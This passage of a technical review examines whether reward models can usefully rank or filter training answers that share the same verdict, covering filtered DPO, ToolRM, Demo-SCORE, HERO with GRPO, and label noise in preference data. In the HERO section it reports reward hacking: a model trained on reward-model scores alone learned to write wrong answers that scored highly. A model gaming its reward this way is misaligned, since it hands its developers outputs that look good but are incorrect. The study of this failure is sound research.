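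However, the 4.10% gain is only about two standard errors from zero. The comparison was with ordinary DPO on all the pairs, with no matched random subset, and filtered DPO could make twice as many passes over its shrinking dataset. The filter also learned from labels produced by the same gold reward that the researchers used to score the results.

A test on Anthropic's preference data also used GPT-4o and human annotators as judges. A quarter of the responses came from the original dataset, and the language model wrote the rest. With GPT-4o as judge, ordinary DPO beat the starting model 54.3% of the time on helpfulness and 89.1% on harmlessness, while filtered DPO beat it 62.8% and 94.4% of the time. In a small blind test with 50 prompts of each kind, human annotators preferred the filtered model's answers 66% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness. Because the data again mixed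 sources of different quality, the filter had an easier task than ranking answers of the same kind.

Morimura and colleagues also tried a more cautious filter, which discarded a pair only if the language model's response won by a certain margin. A larger share of the pairs it discarded were poor, but it also kept more poor pairs, and the trained models were generally worse. In this setting, keeping poor pairs apparently did more harm than losing some good ones.

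### Comparisons with random subsets of the same size

A matched random subset shows whether a filtered set's gain comes from better examples or only from training on fewer of them.

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) reports comparisons of this kind. Selene Mini is a small language model that evaluates other models' answers. Its developers used ArmoRM, an off-the-shelf reward model, to filter four of their largest training datasets, which they suspected varied widely in quality. They then trained on one dataset at a time, comparing items selected by the reward model with the same number selected at random from the same dataset, for example 20,000 of each. The tests measured accuracy on held-out comparisons and correlation with held-out ratings.

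Filtering was highly effective for some datasets and less effective for others. Based on the selection formula, this could be because quality varies more in some datasets, or because the reward model's scores track quality more closely in some than in others.

The developers used these results to decide which datasets to filter, so the finished model's good performance is only weak evidence that filtering helps in general. The examples also had different labels, since the datasets train a model to give a range of ratings and verdicts. The experiment shows that a reward model can select better training data than random selection does, but not that it can do so among examples with the same label.

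*ToolRM* is closer to the example of the 1,000 approved answers. Its fine-tuning data were 16,000 examples of tool use from public datasets, all meant for the model to imitate. The paper compares Llama models with 8 billion parameters fine-tuned on all the examples, on a random 8,000, and on the 8,000 that its reward model scored highest. Each run made one pass over its data with the same settings, so the two runs on 8,000 examples involved the same amount of training. The reward model had been trained on correct and incorrect tool calls, not on human preferences.

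| Test | Before fine-tuning | All 16,000 | Random 8,000 | Top 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, level 1 | 67.9 | 57.4 | 49.9 | 63.7 |
| API-Bank, level 2 | 66.2 | 63.5 | 54.1 | 66.2 |
| Average of the other four tests | 47.5 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Average of all six tests | 54.0 | 61.0 | 58.4 | 62.5 |

On average, training on the filtered half gave scores 4.1 points higher than training on the random half and 1.5 points higher than training on the full data. The researchers conclude that the reward model identifies high-quality data. But the whole gain comes from API-Bank, a benchmark of tool-use dialogues. On the other four tests, training on the random half gave slightly higher scores.

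Fine-tuning on the full data had also made the model worse at API-Bank, and filtering mostly reduced that loss. The examples that the reward model rejected may have been poor, or they may have been good but in a style that didn't suit API-Bank. The model trained on the random half scored much lower there than the one trained on the full data, so API-Bank scores seem to depend heavily on which examples the model sees. The comparison used only one random subset, so chance could explain part of the gap.

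### Successful robot demonstrations

In robotics, a person can steer a robot through a task so that a control program, called a policy, learns to reproduce the movements. If researchers discard the failed attempts, every remaining demonstration has the same label, "success".

In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025), Chen, Lessing and colleagues found that some successful demonstrations are bad examples for a robot. A person steering the robot can pick up a marker pen by the edge of its cap, but a policy that copied this grip often failed. Their method, Demo-SCORE, finds such demonstrations by letting the policy try the task.

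The researchers first train a policy on all the demonstrations. They run it at several stages of training and record which attempts succeed. Small classifiers then learn to predict success from the robot's physical state, such as the positions of its joints, and the researchers keep the one that works best on attempts from the last stage. A demonstration stays in the dataset if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(s_t) > \gamma$$

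where $s_t$ is the robot's state at moment $t$, $T$ is the number of moments, and $g$ is the predicted chance of success. The threshold $\gamma$ is the classifier's average prediction over the attempts it trained on. Finally, a new policy trains on the demonstrations that remain.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to place a square nut over a peg. Filtering removed between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations and raised average success across six demonstration mixtures from 79.9% to 94.4%. On four tasks with real robots, success rose by 15 to 40 percentage points, with 30 trials per task.

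Chen and colleagues compared these policies with ones trained on all the demonstrations, not on a random subset of the same size. But a random subset would have contained roughly the same mixture of strategies, so its smaller size alone probably wouldn't produce gains this large. The outcomes of the policy's attempts also gave the filter extra information. Another method used the successful attempts as additional training data and reached 88.2% on the nut task, so the extra information may account for some of the improvement but not all of it. The researchers also deliberately combined different strategies, which gave the filter larger differences to find than a more ordinary dataset might contain.

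Demo-SCORE measures whether a particular policy can learn from a demonstration, something human judges may be unable to tell. This difference could also matter for text, because a reward model trained on human preferences estimates how much people will like an answer. An intricate proof might deserve a high score and still be a poor training example for a small language model that can't follow the argument.

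Chen and colleagues recommend filtering for the last stage of training, because it narrows the range of situations the policy has seen, and that range may matter more in pretraining. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering during the pretraining of vision-language-action (VLA) models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. The researchers pretrained the models on human demonstrations in simulation and fine-tuned them on 24 target tasks. They then tested every version of each model 50 times per task, for a total of 1,200 attempts per version.

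These researchers did use matched random subsets. From 5,000 demonstrations, they kept half of the recorded time steps, chosen either by score or at random, and trained for the same number of updates in both cases. The scores came from a formula that calculates progress from positions in the simulator. Neither this formula nor the Demo-SCORE classifier learned from human preferences. Both studies therefore show what selection can do, but not that an ordinary reward model could do the selecting.

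The approach-aware version of the formula scores reaching for the object separately from handling it, while the object-centric version combines the object's progress with the gripper's distance from it. The researchers filtered either whole demonstrations or short chunks of movement. The table shows the difference in success rate compared with random selection, in percentage points.

| What the filter selects | Score | SmolVLA | X-VLA |
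|---|---|---|---|
| Whole demonstrations | Approach-aware | +1.08 | +5.75 |
| Chunks | Approach-aware | +3.08 | +2.58 |
| Chunks | Object-centric | +3.17 | −3.00 |

Trained on all the data, SmolVLA succeeded 5.08% of the time and X-VLA 25.75%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of a difference would be about 0.9 points for SmolVLA and 1.8 for X-VLA. The gain of 5.75 points is hard to attribute to luck in the test, but the gain of 1.08 could easily be luck. Training runs vary too, and results changed considerably when the researchers repeated some of their other comparisons with new random seeds. The scoring rules also cover demonstrations in which the gripper never touches the object, so some of the benefit may come from removing failures.

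A score that agrees with human judgement doesn't guarantee a gain. Three annotators marked wasted movement in 50 demonstrations. The correlation between their judgements and the scores for whole demonstrations was 0.526 for the approach-aware formula and 0.612 for the object-centric one. By the selection formula, keeping the top half would raise quality as the annotators saw it by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Yet the object-centric formula, which agreed with them slightly more, produced the only loss in the table. (The loss came from filtering chunks, whereas the annotators' judgements covered whole demonstrations.)

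The random subsets also show how much variety can matter. For X-VLA, training on randomly chosen chunks led to a success rate 3.58 points higher than training on the same amount of data from randomly chosen whole demonstrations. That difference is larger than most of the gains from filtering. Random chunks preserve parts of nearly every demonstration, while choosing whole demonstrations drops about half of them completely.

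Yan and colleagues also tried using the scores without discarding any data. They added a quality grade from 1 to 5 to the written instruction in every pretraining example, and asked for grade 5 when they tested the model. Grading worked better than filtering on average for SmolVLA, but filtering worked better in all four comparisons for X-VLA.

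## What do reward models add when every answer gets the same verdict?

When a verifier passes every answer to a prompt, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for mathematics gets no training signal from those answers. A reward model can still score them differently, and a developer can train on the differences without discarding any data.

The usual method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dates from 2024. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

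$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose six of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. Training therefore reinforces the six correct answers equally, however much they differ in quality.

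If all eight answers are correct, the average is 1 and every difference from it is 0. The advantages are then all zero, and so is the policy gradient, the change that training would make to favour some answers over others. The same happens if all eight are wrong. The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

These groups become common as a model improves. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight answers right in 43% of groups, and one that solves it 99% of the time does so in 92%. A model that solves it only 5% of the time gets all eight wrong in 66% of groups.

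One response is to skip groups of answers that all get the same verdict. *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this when training a generative reward model, on the grounds that the questions are either too easy or too hard to be useful. Skipping these groups saves computation, but the model can't learn from any differences between their answers.

### How HERO combines the two kinds of reward

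A developer could replace the verifier with a reward model, whose scores rarely tie, but this can badly reduce accuracy. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on reward-model scores alone, using problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. The average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% by step 100. The model had learned to write wrong answers that scored well.

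Their method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), lets the verifier decide roughly how much reward an answer gets and the reward model make small adjustments. The verifier first sorts a prompt's answers into correct and incorrect. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores separately within each set:

$$t = \frac{z - z_{\min}}{z_{\max} - z_{\min} + \epsilon}, \qquad \hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha t & \text{if the verdict is incorrect} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta t & \text{if the verdict is correct} \end{cases}$$

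$z$ is the reward model's score for the answer, and $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among the answers to that prompt with the same verdict. $t$ runs from 0 for the lowest score to about 1 for the highest. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the widths of the reward ranges for incorrect and correct answers, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, incorrect answers get rewards between −0.1 and 0.1 and correct ones get between 0.9 and 1.1, so a correct answer always gets a higher reward than an incorrect one.

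Suppose four correct answers score 2, 4, 5 and 8. The score of 4 is a third of the way from the lowest to the highest, so its reward is $0.9 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.97$. Another four correct answers score 5.00, 5.02, 5.03 and 5.06, which are spaced in the same proportions, so they get the same rewards:

| Widely spaced score | Closely spaced score | HERO reward | Difference from group average | Advantage after dividing by $s$ |
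|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 | 0.90 | −0.092 | −1.27 |
| 4 | 5.02 | 0.97 | −0.025 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 5.03 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 5.06 | 1.10 | 0.108 | 1.50 |

The differences in the second column are probably noise, but rescaling stretches them to fill the whole range.

HERO also gives each prompt a weight, which partly corrects for this:

$$w(\sigma_u) = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma_u - \bar{\sigma})}}, \qquad r_{\text{final}} = w(\sigma_u)\,\hat{r}$$

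$\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for the prompt, $\bar{\sigma}$ is its running average over training, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight changes. In the listed experimental settings, the weight runs from 0.4 to 3.0 and $k$ is 6. If the running average is 1, the widely spaced scores get a weight of 3.0 and the closely spaced ones get 0.41, so the noise has about a seventh of the influence.

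Tao and colleagues describe the weight as a way to emphasise difficult prompts, but it measures only the spread of the scores. Prompts with both correct and incorrect answers tend to have a large spread, because the reward model usually scores the correct ones higher. So groups in which every answer is correct probably get low weights.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division by the standard deviation $s$ can undo HERO's precautions. When all the answers are correct, halving $\beta$ halves both $s$ and every difference from the average, so the last column of the table is the same whether $\beta$ is 0.1, 0.05 or 0.001.

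In a group with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, a verifier alone gives each incorrect answer an advantage of −1. The lowest-scoring correct answer in the table gets −1.27, so training would push it down harder than it pushes down an incorrect answer to another prompt, perhaps because of a score difference of 0.06. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the correct answer would get −0.09 and the incorrect one −0.5.

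Groups that mix correct and incorrect answers don't have this problem. If the group also includes four answers that fail the check, with scores spaced the same way, most of the standard deviation comes from the gap between right and wrong answers. The correct answers' advantages then range from 0.81 to 1.20, so training still reinforces all four.

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the prompt weight in every kind of group, because the weight multiplies a prompt's rewards and their standard deviation by the same number. Yet Tao and colleagues report that weighting raised the average on easily checked tests from 60.8 to 62.0, and the score on a harder-to-check test from 69.4 to 73.2. Unless these gains were due to chance, they suggest that the training left out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does, or applied the weight afterwards.

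### HERO's results

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model that the researchers first fine-tuned on 2,000 of its own correct solutions. They then trained it on 2,000 easy-to-verify problems, 2,000 hard-to-verify problems, or 1,000 of each. The reward model was AceMath-7B-RM, which specialises in mathematics.

The easy tests were four benchmarks that a program can grade. The hard tests were the 250-problem HardVerify-Math and about 750 textbook questions, with GPT-4o checking whether each answer matched the reference. Each score is an average over the benchmarks. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 on the easy tests and 47.1 on the hard ones.

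| Training problems | Tests | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to verify | Hard | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Easy | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

(For the reward model alone, the scores after hard and mixed training are identical on all four easy benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.)

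HERO did best in all six rows. Its largest lead over both alternatives was on the hard tests after training on easily verified problems, where it scored 66.3. On HardVerify-Math, it beat the verifier alone by 12.2 points, about three standard errors. On the textbook questions, it led by 6.2 points, about two and a half standard errors. These standard errors account for chance in the test, but not for variation between training runs.

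A weaker starting model, OctoThinker-8B, gained less. After the same training, it scored 32.6 on the hard tests with HERO, 30.3 with the verifier and 28.7 with the reward model. On HardVerify-Math, it scored lower with HERO (28.4) than with the verifier (31.6).

Adding the verifier's reward to the reward model's score didn't work nearly as well. With three weightings, the Qwen model scored between 55.9 and 58.7 on the easy tests and between 60.2 and 61.4 on HardVerify-Math, roughly the same as with the verifier alone. A sum also separates answers with the same verdict, so separating them isn't enough to produce HERO's gain. The separate ranges seem to matter because they stop a high-scoring wrong answer from overtaking a correct one.

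### Grading correct and incorrect answers

HERO's gains could have come from grading the correct answers, the incorrect ones, or both, and Tao and colleagues tested these separately, training on easily verified problems. They report that giving varied rewards only to incorrect answers raised scores from 59.4 to 61.4 on the easy tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 on the hard ones. The lower scores apparently come from the run that graded only correct answers, since they don't match the scores for the verifier alone. The hard-test scores appear to cover only HardVerify-Math, since the full method's hard-test score in these experiments, 73.2, is the same as its score on that benchmark.

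| Answers with graded rewards | Easy tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None (verifier alone) | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Correct only | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Incorrect only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Both, without prompt weights | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Both, with prompt weights | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Grading correct answers with a reward model gained 1.2 points on HardVerify-Math, or about three problems out of 250. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so this gain could easily be due to chance. Grading incorrect answers gained 7.4 points. Grading both without prompt weights did about as well as grading only the incorrect ones, though the incorrect-only run may have used weights.

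HERO is therefore much better evidence that a reward model can usefully rank answers marked wrong than that it can rank answers marked right. Some wrong answers contain mostly sound work, but when all eight answers in a group are wrong, the verifier rewards none of them. Training the model towards the one closest to correct could make its first correct answer more likely.

A larger reward model didn't clearly help. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 7-billion-parameter one, HERO scored 62.8 on the easy tests and 71.4 on HardVerify-Math. If the gains depended on very fine distinctions between answers, we might expect a stronger reward model to add more, but the larger model may not have been better at making those distinctions.

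Tao and colleagues also measured how well the smaller model's scores separate answers that pass the check from answers that fail it. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5. Across the mixed groups from one training step, the mean AUROC was 0.79 and the median was 0.92. About 57% of groups reached 0.9, while 14% fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

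These figures don't measure how well a reward model ranks correct answers against one another. A model could have an AUROC of 1.0 and still order the correct answers at random. The results for the scored programs in *Policy Filtration* have the same limitation. AUROC can't be calculated for a group in which every answer is correct, because there is no incorrect answer to compare them with.

### Verdicts that were wrong

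Some of HERO's gain may come from repairing mistakes by the verifier. Checkers often reject correct answers in an unexpected format, such as a list in a different order. Tao and colleagues tested several on 750 answers to HardVerify-Math problems:

| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| math_reward | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify, library version | 38.6% | 1.6% |
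| Math-Verify, verl version | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of at least 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of at least 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The reward model recognised many correct answers that the programs missed, but it also accepted many incorrect ones. Suppose the verifier rejects all eight answers to a problem, four of them only because of their format. If the reward model scores those four higher, HERO rewards them more than the four that are really wrong. That is noise reduction, because the reward model is compensating for false verdicts. (Unit tests for code can be faulty too.)

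The repair explanation fits the results for hard-to-verify training problems well. Training with the verifier alone slightly lowered the model's score on the easy tests, to 47.4. HERO, which combines the verifier with a reward model, reached 56.8, but training with the reward model alone reached 55.1, so most of the recovery didn't require combining them.

False rejections are a less convincing explanation for the 66.3, because the verifier had already accepted a generated solution to each of those training problems, so false rejections should have been rarer. The "hard-to-verify" problems were those whose generated solution had failed the check. Some of those solutions must have been wrong, so that set mixes awkward answer formats with difficult mathematics.

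### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, Schumann and Riezler (2025) asked whether a reward model could pick out sound reasoning among solutions that all reach the right option, some of them through a mistake or a guess.

The researchers had two Llama 3 models write 32 solutions to each of 97,500 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They then trained a small neural network to predict, from the language model's internal state, whether a solution ended in the right answer, without giving it any labels for the reasoning. For 200 questions from each of three test sets, they chose the highest-scoring solution from those with the correct answer, and another language model judged whether its reasoning was sound.

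The table gives the percentage of chosen solutions with sound reasoning. The last column gives the best possible result, which is below 100% because some sets contained no sound solution.

| Language model and test | Random | Shortest | Reward model | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, AQuA | 47.0 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 79.5 |
| 1 billion parameters, MATH | 45.7 | 51.5 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
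| 1 billion parameters, GSM8K | 66.0 | 65.0 | 87.8 | 93.5 |
| 8 billion parameters, AQuA | 81.5 | 87.0 | 90.3 | 96.0 |
| 8 billion parameters, MATH | 63.3 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 92.0 |
| 8 billion parameters, GSM8K | 90.2 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 98.0 |

The reward model beat random choice in every row, even though all the candidates had the same verdict. Choosing the shortest solution explains none of the gain for the smaller language model on AQuA or GSM8K. For the larger model, it explains more than half of the gain, and the reward model's remaining lead of 1.7 to 6 points could be due to chance, since there were only 200 questions.

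A reward model trained only on whether final answers are correct can learn to tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, because sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often. Suppose solutions with sound reasoning are right 95% of the time, while those with flawed reasoning are right 20% of the time, the rate for guessing among five options. A model that recognises the two kinds of reasoning will learn to score them at about 0.95 and 0.2. Because it learns these scores from labels pooled across many solutions, it can give a lucky guess a low score even though the guess has the same label as a sound solution.

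If the label means "this reached the right answer", all the labels are correct and the reward model is making a finer distinction, but if a developer treats it as "this is a good solution", many labels are wrong and the reward model is removing noise. The judge could be wrong about some of the reasoning, though the researchers checked its verdicts against human ones.

Flawed reasoning is most common on questions the language model rarely gets right, where a correct answer is more likely to be luck. Schumann and Riezler therefore estimate the chance that the model's true success rate is better than guessing, and use that chance instead of 1 as the training label for a correct solution. For a five-option question, the label is 0.08 if three of 32 solutions are correct and 0.80 if eight are. This improved the selection in all six rows, by 0.5 to 2.7 points.

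Standard GRPO does nearly the opposite. A single correct answer among 32 gets an advantage of 5.6, while each correct answer gets 1.0 when half are correct. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which narrows the gap to 0.97 versus 0.5.

The researchers also trained the smaller Llama model on AQuA with Dr. GRPO. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 45.1% to 62.5%, but the share of its correct answers with sound reasoning barely changed, from 45.7% to 46.3%. When they multiplied each advantage by the estimated chance that the model could do better than guess, the share with sound reasoning reached 50.0%. Accuracy was 62.6%, so checking only final answers would have shown almost no difference between the two methods.

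### Which correct solutions teach best?

The most reliable solutions may not be the best ones to train on. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores a solution by the average probability that a language model gives to the tokens in the solution's final answer. This score, called CRew, needs no preference data or separate reward-model training.

CRew is reasonably good at recognising correct solutions. On a benchmark where one solution in ten is correct, it chose the right one 27% of the time using a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 13% when the same model graded solutions in words. Choosing the highest-confidence solution out of 16 for each MATH500 problem gave the right answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% when choosing by verbal grade.

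To test confidence as a filter, Du and colleagues had a Qwen model write 30 solutions to each problem in the MATH training set. They kept the correct ones, then trained a Llama model on either those with the highest confidence or those with the lowest. The low-confidence solutions led to significantly better results on MATH500 with each of the three models used to score confidence. Both sets worked better than the original human-written solutions.

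High confidence therefore helps to tell a right answer from a wrong one, but a developer who kept the most confident correct solutions would have chosen the worse training data. Du and colleagues suggest that uncertain solutions contain more variety. If the selection favoured some problems over others, the low-confidence set might also contain more hard problems. The experiment had no random subset for comparison, so it can't show whether low confidence was helpful or high confidence was harmful. Token confidence also differs from the score of a reward model trained on preferences.

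In ReasonGRM, Chen and colleagues make the opposite choice. For each question, they keep the correct reasoning path with the highest value of

$$R^* = \bar{p}_{\text{reasoning}} \times \bar{p}_{\text{answer}}$$

where each factor is the average probability of the tokens in that part. Fine-tuning on the selected paths was followed by a score of 92.1 on RewardBench, up from 90.4 for the starting model. That gain combines the choice of paths with the benefit of training on correct paths at all, so it doesn't contradict the CRew result. The tasks differ as well. ReasonGRM learns to judge pairs of responses, and the model that writes its reasoning paths is a version of the one that trains on them. In the CRew experiment, a weaker model from another family had to learn mathematics from Qwen's solutions.

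Even wrong solutions can be useful training data. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model to write shorter solutions, using 1,000 examples of its own reasoning, many with wrong final answers. The model trained on all 1,000 examples scored 50.0% on AIME25 and 53.3% on HMMT25, two sets of 30 competition problems, while the model trained on only the 421 correct examples scored 43.3% and 33.3%.

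Fan and colleagues conclude that wrong attempts teach useful habits, such as breaking a problem down and checking intermediate steps. But the set containing only correct attempts was also smaller, with 421 examples instead of 1,000, and filtering had removed many long attempts at hard problems. Comparing it with a random 421 of the 1,000 examples would have been fairer.

The difference may not be real, either. The larger gap, between 33.3% and 53.3%, is only six problems out of 30. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same fully trained model scores 59.4% on AIME25 and 32.7% on HMMT25, the latter no better than the correct-only model's single result. The untrained model scored 73.3% on AIME25 in the smaller comparison, so training on either set lowered its score there, though it also made its solutions much shorter.

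### Correct proofs with different virtues

Correct answers can also differ in ways that can't be ranked in a single right order. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) compares 13 recent language models' solutions to 382 competition problems. It compares two models only on problems that both solved, and it requires a complete argument as well as the right final answer. An automatic check of these requirements agreed with more careful judgements 93.5% of the time.

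The proofs differed most in conciseness, which the researchers measured by having a language model remove as much text as possible without changing the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most concise model, would be rated more concise than Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 99% of comparisons. Models differed much less in how easy their arguments were to follow, and the highest-rated model would beat the lowest-rated one about 65% of the time.

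Accuracy was only weakly correlated with conciseness, freedom from heavy calculation, ease of following and variety of methods, with rank correlations between 0.2 and 0.4. Its rank correlation with the ability to use a requested method was 0.89, but the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the proof was also correct.

A reward model would need information about a proof's intended reader before it could rank proofs on most of these differences. An expert may want the shortest argument, while a student may need the steps it leaves out. Petrov and colleagues treat only the ability to use a requested method as always desirable. Their main experiments compare language models' proofs and don't test whether reward models detect the proofs' qualities.

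Such a quality score should apply only to proofs that have passed a correctness check. When the researchers included incorrect proofs, the five most accurate models fell relative to other models in 18 of 20 comparisons across the quality measures. Many wrong proofs looked short and simple because they skipped the difficult part. Step-3.5-Flash, which solved 34% of the problems, rose from seventh place to first for avoiding heavy calculation.

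Asking a model for better style can also make its proofs wrong. A strong instruction to be concise reduced accuracy by a median of 10.9 percentage points, and a milder one reduced it by 5.5, mostly because the models left out essential steps. Rewarding conciseness during training could have the same effect if the verifier checked only the final answer, because a proof with a missing step would still pass.

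## Do the gains come from removing wrong labels?

Filtering can improve a set of approved answers even if the reward model only detects the wrongly approved ones and orders the rest at random. This explanation, noise reduction, requires only that reward models tell bad answers from good ones, which they do fairly well. That task is like judging a pair of answers that differ significantly in quality, and Llama 2's reward model agreed with annotators far more often on such pairs than on pairs of similar quality.

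Noise reduction probably can't explain every gain, though. Morimura and colleagues' simulation of filtered DPO had no reversed labels, but filtering still seemed to help slightly.

### What several filtering levels would show

The explanations predict different results as a developer discards more data. The table shows the expected rise in average quality, in standard deviations, for four versions of the 1,000 approved answers.

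| Share kept | Wrong labels, perfectly detected | Wrong labels, imperfectly detected | No wrong labels, finer discrimination | Wrong labels and finer discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

In the cases with wrong labels, 100 answers are on average two standard deviations worse than the rest, which lowers the overall average by 0.20. With perfect detection, those answers get the 100 lowest scores. Discarding them recovers the full 0.20, and discarding more adds nothing because the reward model can't rank the rest. With imperfect detection, the bad answers score two standard deviations lower on average, but some outscore good answers. For finer discrimination, the scores correlate with quality at 0.25, and the selection formula gives the gains. The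 last column combines perfect detection with a correlation of 0.25 among the correctly approved answers.

Keeping half the data would give a gain of about 0.20 in three of the four cases. A developer could tell these cases apart by keeping 25% and then 10%, because the gain levels off if the reward model only detects mistakes but keeps growing if it also ranks good answers.

The developer observes the trained model's performance rather than the average quality of the data, and training on only 100 answers can itself lower performance. The developer therefore needs to compare each level of filtering with a random subset of the same size. The developer also has to discard more than the plausible share of wrong labels. If 40% of the approvals were mistakes, a reward model that only detected mistakes could keep increasing the gain until 60% of the data remained.

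### How often are labels wrong?

Developers often don't publish the figures needed to estimate how much of the gains come from removing wrong labels. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no statistics on agreement between annotators.

The available figures show substantial disagreement. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers. Annotators for the benchmark *RMB* (2024) agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. For *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two authors judged the same 200 examples and agreed on 78%.

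Turning agreement into an error rate requires assumptions. If every pair has a correct answer and each annotator independently finds it with probability $q$, two annotators agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time, which gives a $q$ of 0.84, so about 16% of the labels would be wrong. But agreement would also be 73% if nobody made a mistake and every pair split the population 84 to 16, in which case those 16% would be minority preferences. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rate how many labels are wrong.

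*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports how often OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about which of two summaries was better. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussing the comparisons. Many of their disagreements may therefore have been oversights that a colleague could point out, though people also sometimes give way without being convinced.

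Removing suspect labels doesn't always help, even if many labels are wrong. The same researchers found that filtering their data generally made the reward model less accurate. Annotators' low-confidence labels were less useful than their confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping workers with lower agreement rates didn't help either.

All of these figures concern comparisons between two responses. Annotators may make fewer mistakes when they only have to decide whether an answer is acceptable.

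### Using reward models to find wrong labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues looked for wrong labels in Anthropic's preference data by training ten reward models on it, each with the examples in a different order. For each pair, they calculated the reward gap between the recorded winner and the recorded loser, averaged across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning that in those pairs the recorded loser received the higher reward on average, even though the models had trained on the label.

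The researchers then asked GPT-4 to label held-out pairs, which they had sorted into groups of 500 by average gap. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 16.4% of the pairs with the lowest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 95.6% of those with the highest gaps.

Wang and colleagues also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made them useful for training. Wang and colleagues concluded that their method can identify incorrect preferences.

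Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked the same dataset with eight existing reward models. On 7.1% of the pairs, none of the models matched the human label, and on another 18.7%, only one to three did. Most of the models therefore failed to match the label on over 25% of the pairs. In one of the pairs where none matched, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the annotator preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a dog bed and toys.

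These methods are circular as a test of whether reward models are right. Suppose annotators labelled 1,000 pairs by tossing a coin. A reward model would disagree with about 500 of the labels. If a developer discarded those pairs, every remaining label would match the reward model, so the reward model would appear 100% accurate. A new model trained on the remaining pairs would learn the reward model's preferences, and one trained on the discarded pairs would learn the opposite. If the discarded labels were reversed, a model could learn the reward model's preferences from those pairs too. These results would look like successful error detection, even though the original labels carried no information about quality.

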